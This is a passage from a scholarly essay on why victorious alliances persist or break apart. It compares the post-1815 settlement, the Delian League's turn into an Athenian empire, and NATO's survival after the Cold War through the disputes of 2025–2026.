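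G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading victor can reassure weaker states by joining institutions that limit its own freedom of action. He treats British policy in 1815 as an early attempt to do this, limited partly because autocrats such as Alexander could not convince others that they would keep their commitments. The regular meetings fit his argument, but the British representatives at Aix-la-Chapelle wrote that the treaties allowed states to resist a breach of the settlement without obliging them to. The meetings ended after seven years and the peace continued for another three decades, so the formal institutions cannot have been the main reason the peace lasted.

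### A balance of power?

The historian Wolf Gruner (1992) defends a version of the traditional answer, describing the Vienna system as a reformed balance of power among several states, with built-in checks. Schroeder, in *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?*, disputes this because Britain and Russia were so much stronger than the rest. In 1816 Russia had about 800,000 soldiers, while Britain, Austria, France and Prussia had 737,000 between them. The Russian army was less formidable than its size suggests, but if states balance against power alone, the other four should have stayed together against Russia. Instead, Austria and Prussia relied on Russia for protection.

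Slantchev offers a more convincing explanation based on self-interest. Russia and Britain could have overturned the settlement, but it had given them most of what they wanted. France and Prussia had more to gain from changing it, but the borders were drawn so that any move by either would threaten a state able to resist. The states with the most at stake would act for themselves, as they did over Belgium, so no general promise to defend the peace was necessary. Self-interest also explains why the system failed after 1856, when Russia no longer had a reason to defend it. The weak point of this explanation is that a state's restraint is easily taken as evidence that it was satisfied. Slantchev tries to avoid this problem by showing that Russia got what it demanded at Vienna before it began to show restraint.

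### Did a strong France hold the victors together?

After Waterloo, Prussia wanted to take Alsace and Lorraine. Tsar Alexander opposed breaking up France. Davis offers the unusual explanation that he thought Austria and Prussia would not risk pursuing independent policies in central Europe as long as France remained a possible danger. Castlereagh also opposed large annexations, because he expected them to provoke a French war of revenge and doubted that Russia would help when it came.

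Alexander may have had other motives. In 1814 he made demands that would have reduced France to a second-rate power. Slantchev thinks Castlereagh and the Austrian minister Metternich later welcomed France into the system partly to keep it from reaching an understanding with Russia. If so, they suspected the Tsar of wanting France as a partner, which Davis denies.

Whatever Alexander intended, the idea matches Phillips and Wolford's finding that victors are less likely to fight each other when the defeated side remains strong. Jervis quotes Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, who reasoned the same way in 1946 when he warned that dividing Germany would remove "the one factor which might hold us and the Russians together". Germany was divided, and the wartime coalition broke up, although it was already failing for other reasons.

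The January treaty shows the limits of this argument. France was nearly as strong in January 1815 as in April, but in January its king wanted allies, so its strength made it useful to two of the victors against the other two. By April Napoleon had returned, and French strength threatened all four. A strong defeated enemy therefore helps to keep the victors together only while none of them can recruit it. By 1854 Britain could again recruit France, whose strength helped it to fight Russia.

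### Did the January treaty break the coalition?

Davis concludes that disputes over the spoils did not make the victors over Napoleon fall out, but his main text does not discuss the January treaty. By his own test they did fall out, because Britain and Austria feared a dominant Russia allied with a growing Prussia and sought help from France, which they had just defeated. Waltz's theory predicts this, and it happened about as quickly as he expected.

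The theory does not predict the alliance's recovery. If fear of Russian power had been the only cause of the crisis, the crisis should have continued, because Russia kept most of Poland and was still the strongest state on the continent. Instead, Britain and Austria accepted a compromise over Saxony and renewed their alliance with Russia and Prussia within three months. Davis is right that the coalition survived, but wrong to treat its members as never having fallen out. Napoleon's return may have kept the quarrel from starting again, but it cannot explain the compromise, which the powers had largely reached before he landed.

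## How did the Delian League become an Athenian empire?

Greek cities formed the Delian League in 478/477 BC to fight Persia. Athens grew stronger than all the other members together, whereas each of the great powers of 1815 could count on others to help it resist an attack. After the Persian danger receded, Athens used force to keep the league from lapsing or splitting into rival camps, until Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC.

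### The allies chose their leader

Persia had invaded Greece in 490 and 480 BC and failed both times. Sparta led the Greek counter-attack, but its commander, Pausanias, made himself hated. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the main ancient account, that the allies refused to serve under the man Sparta sent to replace Pausanias and wanted Athens to lead them instead. The Spartans did not object, because they were tired of the war and thought the Athenians capable and friendly.

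Athens decided which cities would supply warships and which would pay money. The first assessment came to 460 talents of silver. The league kept its treasury on the island of Delos, and its members met in the temple there. At first, according to Thucydides, the allies were independent and made decisions in common councils.

The league's declared aim was to take revenge on Persia by ravaging the king's territory, a task that no particular victory would complete. Later Greek writers reported that the founders sank lumps of iron in the sea when they swore their oaths, apparently to show that the alliance would last until the iron floated. If so, Athens could argue that no member had a right to leave.

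### Naxos and Thasos

The island of Naxos revolted in the early 460s or slightly before, and Athens besieged it and forced it back into the league. Thucydides calls Naxos the first ally that Athens subjugated in breach of the league's rules, and says that Athens later did the same to others. He writes that most revolts began when a city fell behind on its money or ships or refused to serve, because the Athenians were strict about collecting what members owed.

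Naxos revolted while Persia still had a strong fleet. The Athenians and their allies destroyed some 200 Phoenician ships in Persian service later, in about 466 BC, at the river Eurymedon in southern Asia Minor. Athens therefore began to coerce its allies before the Persian threat had faded, and it could plausibly claim to be making Naxos do its share in a common war.

The treatment of Thasos is harder to defend. Thasos revolted in 465 BC, after the victory at the Eurymedon, because Athens wanted the island's trading posts and gold mine on the coast of Thrace. The quarrel had nothing to do with Persia. The Thasians held out for more than two years and asked Sparta to invade Athenian territory, but no help came. When they surrendered, they had to pull down their walls, hand over their ships and give up the mine.

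### Paying for another city's fleet

Thucydides blames the allies for their own weakness. Most of them disliked serving far from home, so they arranged to pay money instead of supplying ships. Athens used the money to enlarge its own fleet. When an ally later revolted, it had neither the equipment nor the experience to fight.

This is a little unfair to the smaller cities. A warship needed about 200 men, more than many of them could spare, and Athens had assigned some members to pay money from the beginning. But his account of how the balance shifted is convincing, and an example shows how quickly it could happen. Suppose a leader has 100 ships and each of its ten allies has 20. If one ally switches to money, it pays for the leader to build and man 20 more ships.

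| Allies paying money | Leader's ships | Allies' own ships | League total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| 7 | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| 10 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The league is equally strong against Persia in every row, but once three allies have switched, the leader has more ships than all its allies combined. Each switch adds only 20 ships to the leader's fleet and spares the ally's citizens from service, so it looks sensible to every city that makes it. A city that foresaw the result could not prevent it by keeping its own 20 ships.

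Unlike the declining state in Fearon's model, the weaker allies were paying for the growth of their rival, Athens. They had reasons to keep paying, because Persia was still dangerous and no single ally could have defeated Athens.

Suppose that while Persia is strong, protection is worth 30 a year to an ally and costs it 10, so it stays willingly. Once the danger fades, protection is worth only 4, and the ally loses a net 6 a year by staying. If it values each year at 0.9 of the one before, as in the earlier examples, leaving for good is worth 60. If it would also lose 60 in a failed revolt, it should revolt only when its chance of success is better than even. That chance might be 60 percent for an ally with its own ships and neighbours who have kept theirs, but only 10 percent for an ally without ships, which therefore stays and keeps paying even though it would like to leave.

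Athens had one serious weakness, which was that it needed the allies' money to pay its crews. By the start of the Peloponnesian War in 431 BC, it was paying its rowers a drachma a day, or about a talent a month for each ship. At that rate, 460 talents would keep about 65 ships at sea for seven months. Athens could crush one rebellious city with money from the others, but a general revolt would have left it with ships it could not afford to man for long. The allies needed to revolt together, but they were scattered across the Aegean and had no common leader except Athens.

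### The treasury moves and the war with Persia ends

By 454 BC the Athenians had moved the treasury from Delos to Athens. The evidence is a series of inscriptions recording the one-sixtieth of each payment that went to the goddess Athena, so a city listed at 100 drachmas had paid 6,000, or one talent. The first list is usually dated to 454. Bannan (2014), in *A Reassessment of Athenian Tribute*, points out that this list may mark either the first year the money was in Athens or only the first year Athena received a share, in which case the treasury may have moved earlier.

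The Athenians may have had an honest reason for moving the league's treasury from Delos to Athens. Persia destroyed a large Athenian fleet in Egypt at about this time, and the money may have seemed unsafe on a small island. But after the move, the city with the largest fleet also held the common funds.

Many allies seem to have been unhappy with Athens between 453 and 449 BC, when several cities are missing from the tribute lists. These cities may have been supplying ships instead of money, or their names may have been on pieces of stone that are now lost. Lewis (1994), in *The Athenian tribute-quota lists, 453–450 BC*, rejects the second explanation, doubts the first for many of the cities, and concludes that there was substantial disaffection.

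In about 449 BC, the Athenian Callias is supposed to have negotiated a peace that kept Persian warships out of the Aegean. Thucydides never mentions it, and the fourth-century BC historian Theopompus called the inscribed text a forgery because its lettering was too recent. Scholars have since found the same lettering on older stones. According to Parmeggiani (2020), most scholars now lean towards accepting the peace as genuine.

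Large-scale fighting with Persia stopped at about this time whether or not anyone signed a treaty, so the argument about the treaty matters less than it may seem. Athens kept collecting tribute. The tribute lists continue for at least 34 years, to about 420 BC, so the payments continued for decades after the war that had justified them.

Nudell's *Ancient Ionia under the Athenian Empire, 454–412 BCE* places the change from league to empire between 454 and 449 BC, as open war with Persia was ending. The change may have been slower, because Naxos and Thasos had already lost their freedom by then, and historians now date several decrees that tightened Athenian control later than they once did.

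### Was Persia still a danger?

If Persia remained a serious threat, the league's survival is easy to explain, because Athens was charging its allies for protection they still needed. The best evidence for this view is what happened after Athens lost a large fleet and army in Sicily in 413 BC. Within a year, Persian governors were helping Sparta and trying to recover the Greek cities on the coast of Asia Minor, which Persia finally regained in 386 BC. The quiet decades after 449 may therefore reflect deterrence by the Athenian fleet rather than the end of the Persian threat. Leeds and Savun raised the same difficulty about quiet years in modern data.

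The danger varied among the allies, however. Athens demanded tribute both from cities on the coast of Asia Minor, which had Persian governors as neighbours, and from islands such as Naxos, which had little to fear once Persian fleets stayed out of the Aegean.

Even in cities close to Persia, rebels turned to the league's old common enemy for help against Athens. Persia probably backed the tyrants who took Erythrae out of the league in the 450s BC, and in 440 BC exiles from Samos allied with a Persian governor to free their island from Athens. Britain and Austria similarly allied with France, their former common enemy, against their own allies in January 1815.

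### Did ordinary people want Athenian rule?

In *The Character of the Athenian Empire*, the historian de Ste. Croix (1954) argued that Thucydides was wrong to believe that the allies hated Athens, and that his own narrative proves it. De Ste. Croix found that in almost every city for which detailed evidence survives, only the wealthy few wanted to revolt, while the common people were loyal. During the disaster in Sicily, for example, the enemy offered freedom to any islanders who deserted the Athenian army. Few accepted, although those who stayed could expect death or slavery. Athens often supported democracies, so poorer citizens may have valued its power as protection against the rich in their own cities.

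This is good evidence that many people preferred Athenian rule to the likely alternatives, but de Ste. Croix goes further than it allows when he assumes that opinion was similar in most cities for which no details survive. His examples can also have other explanations. When the rulers of Mytilene armed the common people in 427 BC to break an Athenian siege, the people refused to obey and the city surrendered. De Ste. Croix takes this as a sign that the people had never supported the revolt, but they were also starving and had demanded that the rulers share out the remaining food.

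According to a review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, Leah Lazar's *Athenian Power in the Fifth Century BC* (2024) argues that the allied cities kept some room to negotiate over their tribute. Byzantium, for instance, had influence because it controlled a trade route that Athens did not want to disrupt. The reviewer stresses that Athens backed these negotiations with force, and that a city had less room to bargain just after a revolt.

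Even a city whose people were content with Athenian rule could not leave the league if they changed their minds, so most of the allies had become subjects rather than members of an alliance.

### What the Mytilenean envoys feared

Mytilene, the leading city on the island of Lesbos, was one of the few allies that had kept its own fleet. It revolted in 428 BC, while Athens was weakened by plague and war with Sparta. Its envoys then asked the Spartans and their allies for help, in a speech that Thucydides reports.

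Mytilene's envoys said that they had joined Athens to free the Greeks from Persia, and that they became alarmed when Athens relaxed its hostility to Persia and began to subdue its allies. They said the allies had been unable to unite in their own defence because so many of them had votes. They argued that Athens had left Mytilene free partly because, when an independent ally joined an expedition, people were more likely to think the city under attack deserved it. Athens could also lead the stronger allies against the weaker ones first, and deal with the strong when they had nobody left to help them.

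They concluded that the only sure basis for an alliance is "for each party to be equally afraid of the other". They meant fear between the allies, not of an outsider, and it works only while each party can resist the other. In the example above, each can do so in the first row of the table, where the allies together have twice as many ships as their leader, but not in the second.

Equal fear is also a fragile basis for an alliance. Mytilene's envoys admitted that whichever side first felt safe enough would break faith, and they defended their revolt as a way to act before Athens did. This again follows the logic of Fearon's model, but Mytilene had waited until most of its possible partners were disarmed. It had wanted to revolt before the war, but Sparta refused to help.

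The speech is partisan, since the envoys needed to justify deserting an ally. Thucydides may also have written what he thought they would have said if they were being frank. Mytilene was also forcing the other cities of Lesbos to unite under its own rule. The Athenian politician Cleon replied that a city Athens had left independent and treated with honour had no oppression to complain of. But Mytilene had reason to fear Athens even if it had not yet suffered, because it had seen what happened to other allies.

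Sparta's help came too late. The Athenian assembly voted to kill every man in Mytilene but changed its mind the next day. Athens still executed more than a thousand men, by Thucydides' figure, seized the city's ships and gave most of the land on Lesbos to Athenian settlers.

### Absorption as a separate danger

Besides abandonment and entrapment, weaker allies risk absorption, in which the strongest ally takes away their independence. Guarding against abandonment can make absorption more likely. A weak city that fears Persia has good reason to pay for a larger Athenian fleet, but Athens can later use that fleet to stop the city from leaving the league.

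A strong leader does not always absorb its allies, since willing allies may cost it less than subjects, or it may lack the strength to absorb them. This case does not show how often absorption happens, but it does show why an alliance's length is a poor measure of its members' consent. The Delian League lasted more than seventy years, over five times the average for the defensive alliances in Duffield's figures, but for much of that time most of its members were not free to leave.

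The Greeks remembered how the Delian League had become an empire. When Athens founded a new league in the 370s BC, this time against Sparta, it published terms promising that members would remain free, pay no tribute and receive no Athenian garrison, and that Athenians would own no land in their territory.

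## Why did NATO outlive the Soviet Union?

Like the Delian League, NATO has one member far stronger than the rest, but since 1969 its treaty has allowed any member to leave on a year's notice. No member has left since the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and the alliance has grown from 16 members to 32. Several leading realists had expected it to fade away.

### What the realists predicted

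In 1990 the American realist John Mearsheimer argued that the Soviet threat held NATO together. He thought that if the Cold War ended completely and Soviet troops left eastern Europe, American forces would probably go home and NATO would stop working as an alliance, though it might still exist on paper.

In the autumn of that year, Waltz called NATO a "disappearing thing" and wondered how long it would remain "a significant institution even though its name may linger on" (quoted in Hellmann 2006, *Inevitable Decline versus Predestined Stability*). In 1993 he went further and wrote that NATO's years were numbered, if not its days.

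| Author and date | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer, 1990 | American forces leave and NATO stops functioning, perhaps keeping its name | After a Soviet withdrawal, no date given |
| Walt, June 1990 | NATO declines slowly unless the Soviet threat revives | No date given |
| Waltz, autumn 1990 | NATO loses its importance, perhaps keeping its name | No date given |
| Waltz, 1993 | NATO dwindles and finally disappears | Years rather than days |
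| Mearsheimer, 2001 | The United States probably withdraws its forces from Europe | "In the immediate years ahead" |

Mearsheimer's 2001 forecast is the easiest to check, and it was wrong. The two from 1990 that allowed for NATO surviving in name are harder to judge. They were about what the alliance would be able to do, so its membership alone cannot show that they were wrong.

Some scholars outside the realist school were also unsure whether NATO would last. Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of international institutions, declined in 1992 to predict that NATO would still exist in 2000. By 1996 he and Celeste Wallander expected it to reach "a ripe old age", because its institutions could be put to new uses. Others expected the Western democracies to stay partners because they shared values, with or without NATO.

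### More members and fewer soldiers

NATO took on new missions in the Balkans. It bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and then sent about 60,000 peacekeepers to Bosnia, and in 1999 it bombed Serbia for 78 days over Kosovo. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the members invoked their promise of mutual defence for the first time. From 2003 NATO commanded the international force in Afghanistan, which had more than 130,000 troops from about 50 countries at its peak.

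The alliance also took in new members. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, and seven more followed in 2004. Of the 16 countries that have joined since the Cold War, 14 had been under communist rule. The other two, Finland and Sweden, joined in 2023 and 2024.

Meanwhile the forces that had faced the Soviet Union shrank. In early July 1990 NATO announced that its members would draw up new force plans together. According to Waltz, its main European members announced large cuts of their own before the month ended, without waiting for these plans. The table gives approximate figures.

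| Year | Members | European members' defence spending, share of GDP | American troops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | 16 | 3% | Over 300,000 |
| 1999 | 19 | 2% | 100,000 |
| 2014 | 28 | 1.5% | 65,000 |
| 2024 | 32 | 2% | 80,000–100,000 |

West Germany had nearly 500,000 soldiers in the late 1980s, while the united Germany had about 180,000 in 2014. The United States shipped its last tanks home from Germany in 2013 but sent some back within a year.

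Waltz and Mearsheimer were therefore partly right about the first two decades. NATO became much less able to fight a large war in Europe, which its members had founded it to do. But it kept functioning. Its members maintained a joint command and took NATO into combat, which they had never done during the Cold War. NATO ran a war in Afghanistan for over a decade, so it was still significant, even if it fought that war badly.

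The usual reasons for victors to fall out were also weak. The allies had no conquered territory to divide. The United States, the strongest ally, was an ocean away, and few Europeans feared it would attack them. This explains why NATO's members did not come into conflict with each other, but not why the alliance did not lapse.

### Did Russia remain a threat?

Some realists reply that the threat never entirely went away. Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons and the largest army in Europe. Poland and the Baltic states had lived under Soviet domination and wanted protection in case it returned.

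Fear of Russia explains well why those countries joined, but less well why the older members stayed. In 1996, Russian soldiers began serving alongside NATO's in Bosnia, and Russia's army lost a war against separatists in Chechnya. Portugal, at the far end of the continent, stayed in NATO, as did Norway, which borders Russia. If fear of Russia had been the main reason for staying, the members with the least to fear should have lost interest first.

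A more careful version treats NATO as insurance. Suppose membership costs a country 1 unit a year beyond what it would spend on defence anyway. If a serious threat has a 3 percent chance of returning each year, and having allies then would be worth 50 units, membership is worth 1.5 units a year and the country should stay. At a 1 percent chance, membership is worth 0.5 units and the country should leave. The allies made membership cheaper by cutting their armies, so even a small remaining threat could justify staying.

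That reply is plausible, but nobody recorded what governments thought the chance was, so defenders of the theory can choose a number that fits afterwards. The reply would be testable if they specified in advance how small the threat must become before members leave.

A realist who argues that NATO survived because Russia was still dangerous disagrees with Waltz, whose account of NATO's survival is the best-known realist one. Waltz wrote in 2000 that nobody could say whom NATO was guarding its members against, and that the new members' military security was not in danger.

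### Did the United States keep NATO for its own purposes?

Waltz (2000) argues in *NATO expansion* that the United States preserved NATO to keep control over European states' foreign and military policies. He concedes that large organisations are hard to close, partly because their officials want to keep their jobs, but considers American influence more important.

Waltz's best evidence is from 1991, when France and Germany hoped to build a separate European defence organisation. Reginald Bartholomew, an American under-secretary of state, wrote to warn the European allies against forming independent positions on defence, and the plan became a European "pillar" inside NATO. Waltz also quotes John Kornblum, a senior American diplomat, who called the alliance "a vehicle for the application of American power and vision" in Europe.

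Waltz also attributes NATO's growth to domestic politics. President Clinton promoted enlargement in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which all had many voters of eastern European descent. American arms manufacturers lobbied for it because new members would have to buy modern weapons.

American influence cannot be the whole explanation, because the Europeans could have left. Athens besieged Naxos when it tried to leave the Delian League, but the United States did not use force when France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, and France chose to return in 2009. According to Waltz, the Europeans had a reason to stay because they preferred a distant leader to a European one. A senior European diplomat said that they could accept American leadership "but not … one of our own". On this view, NATO's main remaining task was to keep its members from competing with one another, and the United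 States performed it.

This explanation is sensible, but in offering it Waltz gave up much of his earlier theory. He had argued that weaker victors should combine against the strongest, but now accepted that a dominant power can suppress such balancing. If so, an alliance can outlive its enemy as long as its leader is willing to sustain it and the other members prefer that leader to the alternatives. Walt's list of what preserves alliances already included a strong leader.

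Waltz also wrote that realists had erred only by underestimating "America's folly". That defence could excuse almost any failed prediction, since a theorist can always say that a government acted foolishly. But his claim about American influence can be tested, because it implies that NATO will decline if the United States loses interest in it, regardless of the size of its headquarters or how closely its members' values align. No American government tested this prediction in the first three decades after the Cold War.

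### Can a prediction without a deadline fail?

Waltz also defended his theory by arguing that it could predict what would happen but not when. He thought a new balance of power was forming, slowly to the people living through it but "in the blink of an eye" in historical perspective.

Hellmann objects that realists never specified how quickly a threat disappears or how soon afterward an alliance should dissolve. He shows that they allowed more time as NATO survived. In 1997 Walt still expected NATO to end "eventually". In 2004 Barry Posen, another realist, suggested that Europe might become a less docile ally in another ten or twenty years. Hellmann finds the same vagueness among scholars who expected NATO to last, since they seldom said what would count as its failure.

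The claim that alliances end after losing their enemy can be tested without a deadline if it is stated as a hazard rate, the chance that a surviving alliance ends in a given year. About 22 years passed between the end of the Soviet Union and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. If NATO had faced a 20 percent chance of ending each year, it would have had less than a 1 percent chance of lasting that long. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against the view that allies part within a few years of losing their enemy.

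NATO's survival is only weak evidence against the more modest claim that a reduced threat makes an alliance more likely to end. Leeds and Savun's estimate for bilateral alliances implied that a reduced threat would raise a 5 percent annual chance of ending to about 8 percent. An alliance would then have a 16 percent chance of surviving for 22 years, compared with 32 percent if the threat had not mattered. The evidence is weak because NATO is a single case and its survival is only twice as likely if the threat made no difference.

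Waltz had also compared NATO with the wrong alliances. He expected it to collapse like four "grand coalitions", two against Napoleon and one in each world war, which he said had broken up after victory. At least one of them survived, since the victors of 1815 renewed their alliance and kept it for years. All four were also coalitions of several great powers fighting a war, whereas NATO was a peacetime alliance that depended on a single great power.

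### What changed when the threat returned?

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022, so realists can fairly say that NATO has an enemy again. This supports Walt's forecast of June 1990 that only a revived Soviet threat was likely to preserve NATO in anything like its existing form. After 2014 the allies stationed multinational battlegroups in Poland and the Baltic states, and European defence spending began to rise. After 2022 the United States sent more troops to Europe, and Finland and Sweden gave up their long-standing policies of staying out of military alliances.

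NATO members' military effort has therefore followed the threat fairly closely, falling after 1991 and rising after 2014, while the alliance's membership has not followed it at all. The theory that states balance against threats explains the effort well. European members could have disproved it by keeping their Cold War armies through the 1990s or by continuing to cut them after 2022.

But the return of the threat cannot explain why NATO survived the 22 years before it. It also did not immediately restore confidence in the alliance. In November 2019, more than five years after the annexation of Crimea, President Macron of France told *The Economist* that NATO was suffering "brain death". Haglund recalls that quite a few Western leaders then thought the alliance was in more turmoil than usual.

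In 2000 Waltz warned that expanding NATO would alienate Russia, strengthen Russians who opposed liberal democracy and push the country towards China. If he was right, NATO's survival and growth helped to make Russia a threat again. But the invasion of Ukraine is weak evidence for this, because a Russian government that wanted to rebuild an empire might have attacked Ukraine whether or not NATO expanded.

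### The quarrels of 2025 and 2026

At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies promised to raise spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Of this, 3.5 points are for core military needs and up to 1.5 points are for related purposes such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. The previous target was 2 percent, which only three members met in 2014. Spain said it could meet its military obligations while spending much less.

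The allies made this promise partly because they doubted the United States would defend them. On his way to the summit, President Trump said his commitment to mutual defence depended on how it was defined, but he then signed a declaration reaffirming that commitment. Engelsberg Ideas' *Regime change and the breaking of alliances* describes European leaders' astonishment at the prospect of NATO's "rapid and possibly imminent demise".

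The dispute over Greenland was different. Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a founding member of NATO. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to gain control of it. A year later he threatened tariffs on eight European allies that opposed him, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force.

NATO continued its usual business during these disputes. In June 2026 its secretary general, Mark Rutte, went to Washington to prepare for a July summit in Ankara (NATO, *Secretary General meets President Trump in Washington*, 2026). The two men met again at Trump's Florida home on 25 November, and NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) and Trump (2026) both described the meeting as outstanding.

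But the two published texts differed. NATO's version stressed the importance of Russia avoiding actions that might expand the war in Ukraine, while Trump's applied this to "Russia and Ukraine". King (2026) explains in *Trump Adds Two Words That Change Meaning of NATO Statement* that the addition made Ukraine equally responsible for not escalating, whereas European governments have long treated Russia as the aggressor. Trump had also recently agreed with President Putin to waive sanctions so that Russia could sell millions of tons of diesel abroad. Trump argues that friendlier relations with Putin make a peace settlement easier to reach.

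On 1 December Rutte accused Russia of a campaign of hostile actions and described how the allies were strengthening their defences, according to NATO (2026). The next day the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was due to meet the other foreign ministers in Brussels. The News International's *Rubio to stand in front of NATO amid Ukraine- Russia concerns* (2026) reported that the allies were frustrated by American handling of the war in Ukraine and possible American troop cuts in Europe, and that Rubio planned to press them again to pay more for their own defence. Divisions over Russia were deepening, according to Euronews' *Rubio meets NATO ministers amid deepening divisions over Russia* (2026).

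At the start of December 2026 NATO still had all its members, and they had promised much higher spending but disagreed about the enemy. The alliance's formal survival would be weak evidence that the United States would fight. Since December 2023 American law has barred a president from leaving the treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but it does not oblige a president to send an army if Russia attacks Estonia.

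### A smaller threat or a different government?

A reduced threat does not explain the European side of these quarrels well, because Russia has been fighting a major war on NATO's border for nearly five years and the Europeans are rearming in response.

This explanation fits the American side better. The United States is far from Russia, and many American strategists now regard China as the greater danger. American complaints about European defense spending began long before Trump's presidency. In 2011 Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, warned the Europeans that future American leaders might not think NATO worth its cost. As with France and Russia, allies can drift apart when one needs the other less, even if the other still feels threatened.

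This slow change does not explain the timing, however. The United States changed presidents in January 2025, but Russia was no less dangerous than it had been a few months earlier, when the previous American government was arming Ukraine and calling NATO the most successful alliance in history. Going by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel's results, democracies rarely leave an alliance because of a new leader. But the United States has not left, and those results concern alliances that end, not alliances that lose credibility.

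Domestic change therefore best explains when the crisis came, and the lower American need for NATO helps explain why a president could risk it. The two causes also interact, because a president can more easily treat an alliance as a bad bargain when most voters do not feel their safety depends on it.

Neither explanation covers Greenland well. An ally that demands another's territory is itself becoming a threat, and Walt listed this among the reasons alliances end. The closest parallel is Athens's demand for the mine on Thasos, though Athens used force. Like the Greek cities, Denmark relied for protection on the state that was threatening it.

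The Hague pledge does not help separate these causes, because European governments would have reason to spend more whether they feared Russia or American abandonment. The next change of government in Washington should be more informative. If a new president restored the American commitment while Russia remained as dangerous, that would point to domestic politics. If presidents of both parties kept withdrawing troops, that would suggest the United States needs the alliance less than it once did.

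## Do institutions and past investment keep alliances alive?

When the Soviet Union broke up, NATO had a joint command, a civilian staff and forty years of practice working together. Waltz thought these mattered less than American influence. Other scholars think they were the main reason the allies stayed. Building such an organisation costs much more than running it, so governments may keep an alliance that they would not create today.

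### Money already spent and the cost of starting again

This argument is easy to confuse with the sunk cost fallacy. Members cannot recover what they have already invested in an alliance by staying or by leaving, so past investment should not affect a rational choice between the two. The choice should depend on how much they would have to invest to replace the alliance.

Suppose an alliance cost 100 to build and costs 5 a year to run. If its members weight each year's costs at 0.9 of the previous year's, running it indefinitely costs the equivalent of 50 today.

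| Yearly benefit | Value of keeping the alliance | Value of founding it today |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 50 |
| 8 | 30 | −70 |
| 4 | −10 | −110 |

If the benefit falls from 20 to 8, the members should keep the alliance, even though they would no longer form it. If the benefit falls to 4, they should end the alliance, however much they have already spent on it.

Even then they might have a reason to wait. If the benefit is 4, keeping the alliance loses them 1 a year. But if there is a 2 percent chance each year that they will need it again and have to rebuild it for 100, keeping it also saves them an average of 2 a year, which more than covers the loss. This is the insurance argument for NATO with the cost of rebuilding added.

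Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, argues that governments that abandon an institution must bargain over its replacement and may fail to agree. But she considers the difficulty of building and replacing institutions an incomplete explanation for why they last. It is too easy to infer from an institution's survival that its members thought it worth keeping. The Warsaw Pact had also required a large investment, yet its members dissolved it.

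### Assets for one enemy and assets for many purposes

Wallander argues that an alliance's survival depends on what it has built. She calls its rules, procedures and joint forces its assets. Some are specific, which means they lose most of their value outside one purpose, place or relationship, while others are general. American naval bases in the western Pacific, for example, are useful only for conflicts in that region, but an aircraft carrier can sail elsewhere.

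She divides NATO's assets into three groups.

| Purpose | Examples from the Cold War | What happened in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting the Soviet Union | Nuclear weapons based in Europe, large forces near the East German border, most units ready within two days | The allies withdrew 80 percent of the nuclear weapons and kept far fewer units at high readiness |
| Reassuring the members about one another | Multinational commands, no separate German general staff, civilian control of armies | The allies extended many of these practices to new members and partner countries |
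| Any joint task | A permanent council and staff, a military headquarters, shared technical standards | The allies used them in Bosnia and Kosovo |

Wallander expected the allies to drop the first group and build on the other two, and she found that they had. Before her case study, she also stated what evidence would count against her argument, such as NATO surviving by putting its anti-Soviet forces to new uses.

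Many of NATO's useful assets were ordinary. The secretary general's office can circulate a proposal that takes effect unless a member objects, and governments have become reluctant to object. Shared technical standards let one country's fuel hoses fit another's vehicles. An American official told Wallander that without this kind of preparation the allies could not have acted together in Bosnia or Kosovo.

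Her evidence has weaknesses. She interviewed fifteen American officials who had worked on NATO's adaptation, and one analyst, but no Europeans. The officials may overrate how adaptable NATO was because they helped adapt it. She also knew which assets the allies had reused before she classified them as general, so her own objection to explanations made after the fact partly applies to her theory.

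The timing is a bigger problem. Her officials agreed that until about 1993 NATO survived through inertia, American leadership and a feeling that it must not disappear. When war broke out in Bosnia in 1992, NATO had planned and trained only for collective defence. The allies later cut its command headquarters from 65 to 20 and created mobile ones. Williams, in *Crisis Management versus Collective Defense*, argues that people underestimate how difficult this change was. General assets therefore explain what the allies did with NATO after 1993 better than why they kept it until then.

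### Managing the allies as well as the enemy

The second group of assets in the table is central to an earlier theory by Wallander and Keohane, set out in a 1999 chapter that Keohane (2002) reprints in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*. They distinguish threats from risks. A state faces a threat when another state can attack or coerce it and seems to intend to. It faces a risk when nobody intends to attack but mistrust, instability or a misunderstanding could still lead to war.

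An alliance against a threat has to exclude the enemy, but an institution for managing risks works better if it includes the states that might fight each other, so that they can watch and reassure one another. Wallander and Keohane use the term "hybrid" for an alliance that does both. They expect hybrids to survive the loss of their enemy more often, because some of their rules remain useful. They compare this to the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio. Its main skill was raising money, so it turned to birth defects after a vaccine brought polio under control.

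In the 1950s, NATO became a hybrid that both defended against the Soviet Union and restrained West Germany. Its members needed West German soldiers but feared a rearmed Germany. In 1954, after the French parliament rejected a plan for a European army, they agreed to let West Germany rearm inside NATO. The United States and Britain promised to keep troops on the continent, and West Germany accepted limits on its forces. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the allies still had an interest in keeping their armies tied together.

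Wallander and Keohane think a wartime coalition can become a lasting institution for managing risks only if the former allies do not threaten one another, have already built real institutions, and have used those institutions to manage relations among themselves as well as the war.

They find all three conditions only in 1815. From 1812 the coalition against Napoleon had kept senior ministers in almost continuous contact, partly to stop its members from making separate deals with France. In the First World War, Britain and France created a Supreme War Council only in November 1917, and the French general who coordinated their armies from 1918 could not give orders to the commanders under him. In the Second World War, the Soviet Union had no joint command with the Western allies. By 1947 the former allies also saw each other as threats, so better institutions would probably not have saved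 that coalition.

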